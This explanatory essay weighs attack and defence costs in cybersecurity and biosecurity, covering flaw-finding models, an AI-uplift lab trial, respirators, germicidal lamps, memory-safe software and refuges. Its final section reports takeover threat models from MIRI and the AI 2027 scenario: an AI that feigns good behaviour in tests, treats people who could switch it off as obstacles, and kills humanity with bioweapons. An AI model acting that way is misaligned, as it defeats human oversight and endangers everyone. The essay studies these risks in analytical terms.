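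Each site still has to install the correction. If that takes $20,000 worth of staff time and interrupted work per site, installation costs $200 million, twenty times as much as writing the correction. The total of $210 million is only about 2% of the cost of protecting each site separately.

Attackers can copy their work too. They can use an exploit that cost $1 million to develop against every site that hasn't installed the patch. In biology, copying helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker has to make only the first batch of a pathogen, which then multiplies inside the people it infects. Scientists can send a vaccine design around the world in seconds, but people still have to manufacture, deliver and inject every dose.

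### Why more spending can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model of software flaws to study what happens when both sides spend more. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. On average, the number he can use is

A × (N − D) / N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker can expect nine of his to be usable, because the defender has probably found different ones. If each side finds 50, he can expect 25 usable flaws. If each finds 90, he can expect only nine, and if the defender finds all 100, he has none. Equal growth in spending therefore helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

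Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because the enemy can go round it. In 1940 Germany got past France's Maginot Line by going through Belgium. France had not extended the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

The model can also give a cost ratio. The table below shows how many flaws an attacker has to find to expect one that the defender missed.

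| Flaws the defender has found, out of 100 | Flaws the attacker has to find | Defender's effort for each unit of the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1.1 | 9 |
| 50 | 2 | 25 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 100 | about 1 |

A defender who has found 90% of the flaws has put in nine times as much effort as the attacker needs. More spending eventually favours the defence, but a defender who runs out of money halfway is in the worst position.

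The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none are left, and that nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern still holds when they relax the first two assumptions. The third matters more in practice, because programmers keep writing new code. Defenders gain a lasting advantage only if they find most of the flaws faster than programmers add new ones, and repair them.

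The pattern holds only if defenders can cover nearly every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defence. It is also doubtful in biology, where defenders would have to defend against pathogens that do not exist yet.

### The precedent of automatic bug-finding

Software security is a test of what happens when powerful tools become available to everyone. Free bug-finding programs ended up helping defenders more than attackers, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One common type, the fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Another, the symbolic execution engine, works out which inputs would lead a program into each part of its code.

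When earlier tools automated the search for bugs, defenders had better access than attackers to the systems being tested, and organisations interested in defence paid for much of the tools' development. Kapoor and Narayanan infer that society may be able to cope with AI bug-finders too, since these build on decades of such automation.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests another reason why shared tools help defenders. Attackers and defenders who use the same tool will tend to find the same flaws, and attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have already repaired. If both sides find exactly the same flaws, attackers gain nothing unless they search harder or find them first. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, because this overlap favoured defenders but growing effort on both sides might still favour attackers.

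The record since then has been fairly encouraging for organisations with good engineers. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time to fix it before release. The American think tank CNAS (2025) judged that AI had on balance helped cyber defenders so far, but warned that this might not last, partly because the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run, which may favour rich attackers who focus on a few valuable targets.

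### Organisations that cannot use the tools

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and face real risks. They want governments to fund AI-assisted security tests at these organisations, as well as rewards for people who report flaws in products not made by large technology companies.

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that most organisations are closer to the small agency than to Google. These "trailing-edge organizations", as they call them, rely on old software, have few security staff and often fail to install patches promptly. According to British government figures they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

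This neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. Skilled criminals were scarce, so they picked the victims most likely to pay. Suppose a criminal can expect $500 from attacking a small clinic. If the attack takes a week in which he could earn $2,000 elsewhere, he will leave the clinic alone. If an AI agent can do it for $50, the clinic becomes worth attacking, although nothing about it has changed.

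Murphy and Stone expect AI to help attackers write exploits sooner as well, so a clinic that matched today's best defenders might still be too slow. They also expect most such organisations to spend more only after an attack has hurt them.

The cost of defence can rise more slowly than the number of attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a system with several layers of defence and compares how fast defenders detect an intruder with how fast the intruder gets past each layer. In this model, a small improvement in the defenders' relative speed can make up for an exponential increase in the number of attacks. If they become relatively slower, they need more layers. Defenders can also slow the intruder by limiting how fast data leaves the network, locking accounts after failed logins or requiring human approval for risky actions. A clinic could afford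 some of these measures, though somebody would have to set them up and respond to the alarms.

The bug-finding precedent is therefore good evidence about software that a competent company maintains, such as a browser, but weak evidence about a water utility running unmaintained software, because finding flaws there mostly helps the attacker.

### Biology favours the attacker

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity. It cites only one study for this, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND. According to Turner's summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), the study compares attackers and defenders in five respects and concludes that four favour the attacker.

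Pathogens spread faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions every year. An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and possible engineered variants, but defenders have to prepare for all of them. The attacker can also keep trying until an attack succeeds, and a single success could be catastrophic. The defenders' only advantage is better access to money, laboratories and open science, and this may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

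The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a list of advantages rather than a measurement, and the cost comparison overstates the attacker's advantage. If a pathogen costs $500,000 and the defence $5 billion, the ratio is 10,000 to one. But if only one attempt in 50 works, each success costs the attacker $25 million on average, and the ratio falls to 200 to one. The attacker also risks arrest with every attempt. Defence spending is useful even if nobody attacks, because vaccine factories and response teams also help against natural outbreaks.

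The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. This suggests that the price of tools was not what held most attackers back. The worst attacks, though, might be so rare that a few decades without one are weak evidence that the risk is low.

Defenders also cannot count on better AI to protect them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

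### The trial with 153 novices

Whether AI makes biological attacks cheaper depends partly on how much it helps people do laboratory work, which takes more than knowing the instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

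The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also took about six days less to do it. Across the tasks, they got further through most of the individual steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely,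 to 2.6 times.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not always spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

The main result is weaker than one might expect from the number of participants. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed, but so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into a complete project, all of which would make a real attack harder. But four hours of training may not have been enough for participants to get the best out of the models.

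The models are also out of date. Hong and colleagues mention newer tools for biologists that make fewer errors with genetic sequences, and such errors were one of the main weaknesses in the trial. They caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into virologists, but it is much weaker evidence about late-2026 models or people who already have training.

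Even the top of the estimated range would change the cost ratio only modestly. If every attempt became 2.6 times as likely to succeed, the average cost of a success would fall by about 62%. In the example above, the ratio would go from 200 to one to about 520 to one, still far below the 10,000 to one for an attack that always works. The larger danger is that AI might increase the number of people able to try at all, and a trial in which almost nobody finished provides little evidence about that.

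### What defence needs and what it gets

The White House estimated in 2021 that its pandemic preparedness plan would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, and Congress never fully funded it. The Biden administration's 2025 budget request proposed $800 million to help about 2,000 poorly funded hospitals adopt basic cybersecurity protections, or about $400,000 each. It proposed another $500 million to encourage more advanced measures.

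The best-known new commitment comes from the OpenAI Foundation. In 2026 Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. That is about 0.2% of the cost of the pandemic plan, and the programme also covers cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion over the following year, spread across several programmes.

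Its largest figure, $25 billion, covers medical research as well as resilience. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* reported that the foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. OpenAI itself promised $10 million in credits for using its models in cyber defence, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*.

Organisations already spend far more than this on protecting computers. Murphy and Stone cite a projection of $213 billion for 2025 alone. The problem in cyber defence is therefore less a shortage of money overall than a shortage in the places that need it. A bank, for example, can buy protection for itself without making the local waterworks any safer.

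Small grants are more useful than their size suggests if they pay for defences that people can copy. A $10 million grant could pay to fix a program that 10,000 utilities use, but would buy basic protection for only 25 hospitals at $400,000 each. Zaremba says the foundation will concentrate its cyber spending on organisations with fewer resources. They will probably need help installing software as much as they need the software itself.

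Biological defence offers fewer ways to save money, because factories, stockpiles and trained staff need funding every year. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes nearly 30 years of "boom-and-bust" White House interest in leading on biosecurity, across six administrations. War on the Rocks reports that the US government has also been losing expertise on unconventional weapons. The Air Force closed its Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies in 2025 to save money, although the centre's budget was small. A grant can start a monitoring network, but if the money stops after three years, an attacker can wait until then to act.

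### When a bad ratio is worth paying

A defence can be worth buying even if it costs thousands of times as much as the attack. The sensible comparison is between the cost of the defence and the loss it prevents:

C < r × L

Here C is the yearly cost of the defence, L is the loss from a successful attack, and r is how much the defence reduces the yearly chance of that loss. The attacker's spending isn't in the formula, although it may affect how likely an attack is.

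In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, counting deaths and illness as well as lost output. A defence that cost $10 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such a loss by about 0.06 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.94%, even if an attacker could cause the pandemic for $1 million. By the same reasoning, spending $1,000 to prevent an attack that would do $500 of damage would be foolish, however much the attack cost.

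The ratio of defence costs to attack costs matters more when defenders have to pay again after every attack. If a country spends $500 million to contain each outbreak, 20 outbreaks cost it $10 billion, while an attacker who spends $1 million on each spends $20 million. A permanent defence that also cost $10 billion but stopped every outbreak would be cheaper from the 21st attack onwards, and an attacker could no longer bankrupt the country by repeating the attack.

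Spending half the necessary amount may bring less than half the benefit. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who invests only if he expects a profit. In some of its examples, the defender does best by investing heavily, because the attacker might respond to a smaller investment with a large one of his own. In others, the defender may do just as well by spending nothing.

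A defence can also make other attacks more likely. In the Effective Altruism Forum essay, a country builds impenetrable walls against one neighbour. Another neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, and the walls remove that fear. Similarly, burglars who find one clinic well protected may try the next, so the protection benefits society less than it benefits the clinic.

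The organisation that would pay for a defence often bears only part of the loss from an attack. Suppose an attack would cost a clinic $200,000 and its patients and neighbouring hospitals another $2 million. Suppose also that a defence costing $50,000 a year would reduce the yearly chance of an attack by five percentage points. The defence is then worth $10,000 a year to the clinic and $110,000 to everyone together. The clinic will reasonably refuse to buy it alone, but a government that contributed $40,000 a year would save the patients and neighbouring hospitals an expected $100,000 a year.

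## Protections that need neither warning nor recovery

A country doesn't have to pay for a permanent defence again with each attack, and the defence can work even when warnings are late, responses are slow or repairs are sabotaged. An air filter in a school removes a virus whether or not anyone has identified it. A program without a certain kind of flaw resists every worm that needs that flaw, including worms not yet written. Some of the defences below are less automatic. People need an alarm to know when to put on respirators, for example, but respirators work even if scientists haven't identified the pathogen.

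### How much transmission a defence has to block

Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If a defence blocks a share e of transmission, then

R_after = R_before × (1 − e)

If R is 5, blocking 80% of transmission lowers R to 1, so an outbreak shrinks only if the defence blocks more than 80%. At 90%, R falls to 0.5. A hundred cases then lead to 50 more, those lead to 25, and the outbreak ends after about 200 cases in all. The threshold is 50% for a disease with an R of 2 and 93% for one with an R of 15, which is typical of measles.

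A defence that misses the threshold can still gain a lot of time. Blocking 70% of transmission lowers an R of 5 to 1.5. One case then leads to about eight new cases in the fifth round of infection, instead of 3,125.

Defences also combine well. If two work independently and each blocks 60%, together they let through 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Blocking the other 84% is enough for an R of 5, although neither defence would be enough alone.

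### Respirators

*The four pillars* (2025), from Andrew Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity team at the funder Open Philanthropy, is a plan for defending against unforeseen pathogens. According to 80,000 Hours, the team thinks the plan could at least halve the risk of the worst biological catastrophes. The plan starts from the observation that any pathogen has to enter the body, and the lungs are the hardest route to protect. It compares protective equipment as follows.

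| Equipment | Reduction in inhaled particles | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | less than 10-fold | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10- to 100-fold | $0.50–1 |
| Elastomeric (reusable rubber or silicone) half-mask | 100- to over 1,000-fold | $20–80 |
| Powered respirator, which blows filtered air into a hood or mask | about 10,000-fold | $600–2,500 |

The plan favours elastomeric masks, which can last more than ten years in storage and then six months of use on one set of filters. Gopal and colleagues disagree, arguing that without individual fit testing, which is impractical for millions of people, these masks reduce most users' exposure less than tenfold because air leaks in around the edges. The American workplace regulator credits any half-mask, reusable or disposable, with only a tenfold reduction even after a fit test, though it chose that figure so that nearly all wearers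 would do at least as well. The typical wearer probably gets more than tenfold protection from a well-fitted elastomeric mask, but it would be unwise to count on 100-fold for people who have never worn one.

If masks reduce the infectious particles in both inhaled and exhaled air tenfold, transmission between two wearers falls 100-fold. That would easily end an outbreak with an R of 5 (each case infects five others on average) if everyone wore the masks at every contact. But many elastomeric masks release the wearer's breath through an unfiltered valve, so *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), recommends models that filter exhaled air.

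Keeping an individual worker safe is harder. Suppose a nurse has a 5% chance of catching a lethal disease each day she works unprotected. Cutting that daily risk tenfold would still leave her with a 36% chance of infection over 90 days. A 100-fold cut would leave about 4%, and a 10,000-fold cut about 0.05%. Gopal and colleagues therefore want powered respirators, or something as good, for the workers who have to go out in a "wildfire" pandemic. Current models are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable. The researchers would like one that costs about $200 and that more than 90% of people could wear without a fitting, for long hours over several months.

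The US stockpile of respirators is small. In 2022 it held about 540 million N95s, which would last some 50 million essential workers about ten days at one a day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. The US bought 375,000 reusable elastomeric masks for the stockpile in 2021 and gave away 96,000 of them in a trial programme. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) proposed buying 200,000 as a first step, for about $10 million.

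*The four pillars* proposes buying 30 million for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. The Center for Health Security's proposal implies a price of $50 each. Even at that price, the total would be $1.5 billion, about 2% of the cost of the unfunded American pandemic plan of 2021.

### Keeping vital industries staffed

In *Developing back-up plans to protect vital sectors in catastrophic pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues estimated how many respirators the United States would need to keep people supplied with food, water and power. Most of the team work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) or the Oxford Biosecurity Group. They assumed that between 18% and 82% of the 55 million Americans whom governments classed as essential during COVID-19 would be vital in a much worse pandemic. These workers would need about 29 million elastomeric or powered respirators for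 the first three months. Hospital, military and national stockpiles held about 860,000. Stocks in shops, factories and private workplaces brought the total to 6.6 million.

The estimate of need is very uncertain (11 to 64 million respirators), mainly because nobody has made a proper list of vital workers. Even the low end is well above the stockpiles. But the people who make and deliver respirators, and those who keep them supplied with electricity, would need only about 270,000. The national stockpile could probably cover that, which would at least keep the factories running.

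For everyone else, Mulhall and colleagues suggest ways to manage with less equipment. Employers can split staff into crews that never meet and train people to do each other's critical jobs. They can also house key workers on site, as New York's grid operator did with several dozen people in spring 2020. These measures matter most in control rooms, where a single infection can send a whole shift into quarantine and a power company might run out of operators within weeks.

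When operators live on site, one infected person can infect the whole team. If each of 30 operators has a 1% chance of carrying the virus on arrival, there is a 26% chance that at least one does. Testing and a short quarantine would lower this risk but would not help much against a "stealth" virus that nobody has a test for.

### Cleaner air

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, filters trap particles, and germicidal ultraviolet light damages viruses and bacteria so that they can't multiply. Engineers compare these methods by counting equivalent air changes. A lamp provides one equivalent air change per hour if it disables as much airborne virus in an hour as replacing all the room's air once would remove. Adding 2.5 to a room that already has one would cut the amount of virus in the air by about 71%. Patel and colleagues recommend that every vital workplace have equipment that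 can provide 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour, in addition to respirators.

Older germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers put them high on the wall and point them above people's heads. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength (usually 222 nanometres) that barely penetrates living skin, so they can shine on people directly. Gopal and colleagues say far-UVC could disable 90% of airborne viruses within a minute at levels that North American workplace guidelines allow. The effects of very long exposure on people are less clear, as is the best way to deal with the ozone the lamps produce.

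Results in real buildings are much less impressive so far. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), a randomised trial in homes for older people, put lamps in shared spaces and recorded 596 infections. The main analysis compared infection rates within each period of the study and found no significant difference. A model of all the periods together found 12.2% fewer infections with the lamps. That reduction would lower an R of 5 only to 4.4. But the lamps could not prevent infections in residents' bedrooms, so the trial is weak evidence about how a building with lamps in every room would fare.

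Two newer studies address parts of this problem. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026), a Danish study, included bedrooms, but only one home had lamps in them, one had lamps only in common rooms, and ten had none. Any difference could therefore come from the homes rather than the lamps. UV Medico, one of the participating organisations, also sells such lamps. The French trial in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* is stronger. It installed 848 devices in 12 nursing homes, some with a hidden filter that blocks the ultraviolet light, and swapped the active and inactive homes for a second winter, which ended in April 2026.

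Cleaning a building's air also doesn't protect people when they are elsewhere. Gopal and colleagues report that lamps in American schools in the 1940s helped to suppress some diseases, but worked much less well where the children shared a bus without lamps. If 30% of transmission happens in homes and cars, perfectly clean air in every school, shop and office can prevent at most 70%.

An early version of *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, later revised, estimated that treating indoor air on a mass scale would cut the spread of a measles-like pathogen by 68%, against a target of 98%. That would leave 32% of the spread, and getting down to 2% would take four independent layers of protection, each as effective as the first.

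Installing the equipment after an outbreak begins would be slow. In *Emergency deployment of in-room air filtration systems for pandemic resilience*, Ng, Scott and colleagues (2025) studied improvised cleaners such as the Corsi-Rosenthal box, a household fan taped to several furnace filters. They found that protecting critical infrastructure worldwide would take about five years, although rich regions could finish within one. *The four pillars* suggests a faster option, filling buildings with triethylene glycol, an industrial chemical whose vapour seems to kill pathogens and be safe to breathe. The United States already makes enough to treat all its industrial floor space continuously, but the plan calls for more studies of whether this is safe and effective.

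### Software without certain flaws

The Slammer worm got into Microsoft's database program by sending it a message longer than the space reserved for the message. The excess spilled into neighbouring memory and overwrote the instructions that determined what the program did next. Programmers must prevent this themselves in languages such as C and C++, while memory-safe languages prevent it automatically. Java checks every memory access while a program runs, and the Rust compiler also rejects many programs that might use memory after releasing it.

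Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory errors. Google began writing more of the new code for its Android phone software in memory-safe languages, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. Google could leave most of the old code alone because most memory errors are in recent code, and programmers gradually find and fix the older ones.

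A memory-safe program can still do what an attacker wants. Log4j, the component whose flaw affected thousands of products in 2021, was written in Java, a memory-safe language. The flaw was a feature that fetched and ran code from an address in a message, and memory checks couldn't stop it because it involved no memory error. They also can't stop an intruder who has a valid password.

In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code always does it. The proof covers every possible input, which testing cannot do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia published such a proof for seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps other programs separate from each other. DARPA later paid for an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. Security testers who were given control of the helicopter's camera computer could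 not reach the flight controls from there.

The proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a system of 50 million lines would take roughly 115,000 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this work, since a simple program can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. But people would still have to write the right specification, and a proof that a valve opens on command doesn't protect against forged commands.

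Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything around the code. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs, mostly where the verified parts met unverified ones. Most software proofs had also ignored a side effect of how processors save time, and the Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, used it to steal data.

A water utility can't replace all its software, so the best use of these methods is probably a small verified device between its office computers and its pumps. An attacker who got into the office computers would still have to get past the device to reach the pumps.

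### Food without industry

If these protections fail, survivors will need food. ALLFED grew out of work by the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce on feeding everyone after a disaster that blocks sunlight, such as a nuclear war. Storing several years of food for the whole world would be very expensive, so they looked for foods that people could produce quickly afterwards. Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that seaweed farms could grow the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food demand within 9 to 14 months of a nuclear war, though nobody has expanded seaweed farming nearly that fast. People could eat only part of this directly, because seaweed contains a lot of iodine, and the rest would feed animals or become fuel.

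A cyberattack or pandemic that stopped industry would cut off fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, but not sunlight. Jessica Mörsdorf and colleagues estimated that yields of major crops would fall by 15–37% in the first year, while stocks lasted, and by 35–48% afterwards. In principle, most people could survive this. Emily Cassidy and colleagues found in 2013 that people eat only about 59% of the calories in the world's crops, directly or as meat, milk and eggs. The rest is lost in feeding animals or goes to fuel and other uses. If people ate all the crops directly, a 35% loss would still leave as many calories as they eat now, and a 48% loss would leave about 88% as many.

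The difficulty is getting the food to people. Most regions depend on distant farms, and the lorries that carry the food need fuel. Mulhall and colleagues suggest running engines on gas from heated wood, or using animals for transport and ploughing. They acknowledge that food processing and water treatment without industry need much more research. All these plans assume that countries with food will share it, but a frightened government might ban exports.

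### Refuges

A refuge keeps a small group alive even if everyone else dies. Seth Baum, Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra argued in 2015 that isolated refuges could keep enough people alive to rebuild civilisation. Islands are the cheapest candidates. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 20 island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic and ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest. The 1918 influenza pandemic provides some evidence that island refuges can work. American Samoa turned ships away and had no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

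Mirror bacteria would be harder to keep out, because the wind might carry them. Patel and colleagues considered shelters with filtered air kept at slightly higher pressure than the air outside, so that any leak blows outwards. They also considered sealed suits for going out. They recommend building prototypes and answering basic questions about how well the shelters and suits would work. Switzerland and Finland have bomb shelters with filters for nearly all their residents, but *The four pillars* notes that these would protect only about 0.2% of the world's population, and only until the food runs out.

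The philosopher Nick Beckstead questioned in 2015 whether new refuges would add much. Submarine crews, isolated peoples and the occupants of government bunkers already give humanity some of the same protection, so a new refuge would make a difference only in a disaster that killed all of them but spared the refuge. To protect against a pandemic that spreads undetected, a refuge must already be closed when the pandemic begins. It would therefore have to be occupied at all times, and each new crew would have to quarantine before entering for longer than the disease stays hidden.

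Beckstead's argument is a good reason not to build many refuges before simpler protections are in place. The argument is weaker for mirror bacteria, because submarines have to return to port for food and isolated peoples have no air filters. But a refuge would still save only a few hundred or a few thousand people while billions died, and its occupants could come out only if the danger had passed or they had learned to live with it.

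### Would resilience deter an attacker?

A good enough defence might persuade some attackers not to try. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) base a strategy against biological weapons on this idea in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report led by President Biden's former homeland security adviser. Governments usually deter attacks by threatening punishment or denying attackers the means to succeed. The report argues that this is not enough for biological weapons, because the attacker may stay unidentified or belong to no state, and the tools are spreading. It instead proposes limiting the damage and speeding up recovery until attackers lose confidence that an attack will "succeed, scale, or deliver strategic benefits".

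The report recommends national monitoring for unknown pathogens, with a dedicated fund that releases money automatically in an emergency. Biotechnology companies would join a reserve modelled on the one through which airlines lend aircraft to the US military. Hospitals would keep clinical trials ready to start, and the government would invest in deploying protective equipment quickly. The report also recommends compulsory safety tests for advanced AI models, screening of DNA orders and better methods of tracing an attack to its source. The strategy therefore still includes a good deal of prevention and punishment, and limiting an attack's damage is arguably another way to deny the attacker success.

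This should work best against a government that wants a military advantage. If its rival's soldiers and power workers all have good respirators, a pathogen might do more harm to the attacker's own country than to the rival.

Defences are less certain to deter people who want to kill as many others as possible. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of starting a pandemic that would kill a million people, or 100,000 on average. If defences cut the toll to 10,000, the average falls to 1,000. A group that mainly wants attention might then choose a bomb instead. But a group that wants to end humanity has few alternatives, and it may keep trying even at very poor odds. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed repeatedly with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s but did not give up, and in 1995 it killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent.

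Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe. A group that overestimates its pathogen, or has never heard of the respirators, will attack anyway. Governments would have to publicise their defences, perhaps with drills, without revealing the gaps. It will be hard to tell whether this works, because nobody can count the attacks that people decided against. Even if the respirators deterred nobody, they would save just as many lives in an attack.

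### Gaps in the protection

Perfectly protecting half the population would not stop an outbreak of a disease with an R of 5. If half of all people wore flawless respirators and mixed evenly with the rest, the wearers would be safe, but the disease would keep spreading among the others with an R of 2.5.

Permanent defences also wear out. The Federation of American Scientists reports that respirator filters last about five years in storage and the masks often last ten. Replacing a stockpile of 30 million masks every ten years at $40 each would cost $120 million a year, not counting new filters. That is cheap for a national government, but cutting the expense becomes tempting after several years without an emergency, and many American states have thrown out the equipment they bought in 2020 as it expired. Money for new designs is also short. According to *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against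 Biological Threats*, no advanced research programme in the US government covers air filtration, far-UVC and better respirators.

Patel and colleagues assume an almost ideal public response to test whether physical defences could work at all. Real people would cooperate less. Gopal and colleagues cite evidence that tight masks give over 90% of long-term wearers headaches or skin problems. *The four pillars* expects people to tolerate this if infection means certain death, which is plausible when deaths are visible but much less so in a stealth pandemic. Clean air requires far less public cooperation, since a lamp protects even people who think the threat is a hoax, as long as the building's owner has agreed to install it.

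Most of these biological defences are designed for pathogens that people breathe in. They would do little against one that spreads through insect bites or sex, and nothing to protect crops. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, Snyder-Beattie estimates that attacks on people account for more than 95% of biological risk, attacks on agriculture for less than 5% and attacks on the environment for less than 1%. These are personal estimates, and they might not hold if the plan succeeded, because an attacker who saw that people were well protected would have more reason to attack their food.

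## AI systems that escape human control

A person who releases a pathogen may catch it, and a government that does so may lose its own citizens. An AI system that released one against humanity could not catch it and would have nothing to fear from a court. It would still need electricity and computers, which people supply for now.

People may lose control of AI slowly, as they hand over more and more decisions, or abruptly, when a system turns against them. In the abrupt case, the system might understand society's defences better than people do.

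### The case that humanity would lose

The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at everything, including science and war. MIRI's *The Problem* summarises their argument. The organisation's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively soon.

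The argument is that an AI system can finish a long and difficult task only if it keeps pursuing it when something gets in the way. People who might switch the system off or change its goals are obstacles to almost any goal, and the land and energy they use would help the system achieve it. MIRI compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates anyone. MIRI also believes that developers do not know how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend, so it expects a conflict by default.

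To explain why people would lose, MIRI suggests imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans. Each week they would do nearly 200 years' worth of thinking. MIRI acknowledges that experiments would still take time, but the scientists could plan each one as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and could work with microbes or tiny machines, which give quick results.

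The AI system would also choose when to attack. MIRI writes, "It will not offer a fair fight." It would make itself indispensable or stay unnoticed until it could strike decisively. It could prepare several attacks at once, and only one would have to succeed. Good behaviour in tests would offer little reassurance, because a system with no real chance of seizing power has good reason to behave. People would therefore have no small failures to learn from before a large one.

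*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI could escape human control. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. The company slows down in one ending. In the "race" ending, it carries on for fear of losing to China, wrongly believing that it has given its AI the right goals.

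In the race ending of the AI 2027 scenario, the AI system that comes to dominate the world spends about three months covering the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, which silently infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines, so nobody is left to rebuild.

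MIRI explains more clearly why an AI system might act against people than why it would be certain to win. It points out that within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the best. But a Go program doesn't have to build anything, find a supplier or guess what its opponent has hidden. The 90% figure is the judgement of MIRI's leaders, and nobody can measure it.

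### Defences for both sides

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the AI new powers but leaves everyone else's defences mostly unchanged. In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people in 2030 are still helpless against infection. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by then, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

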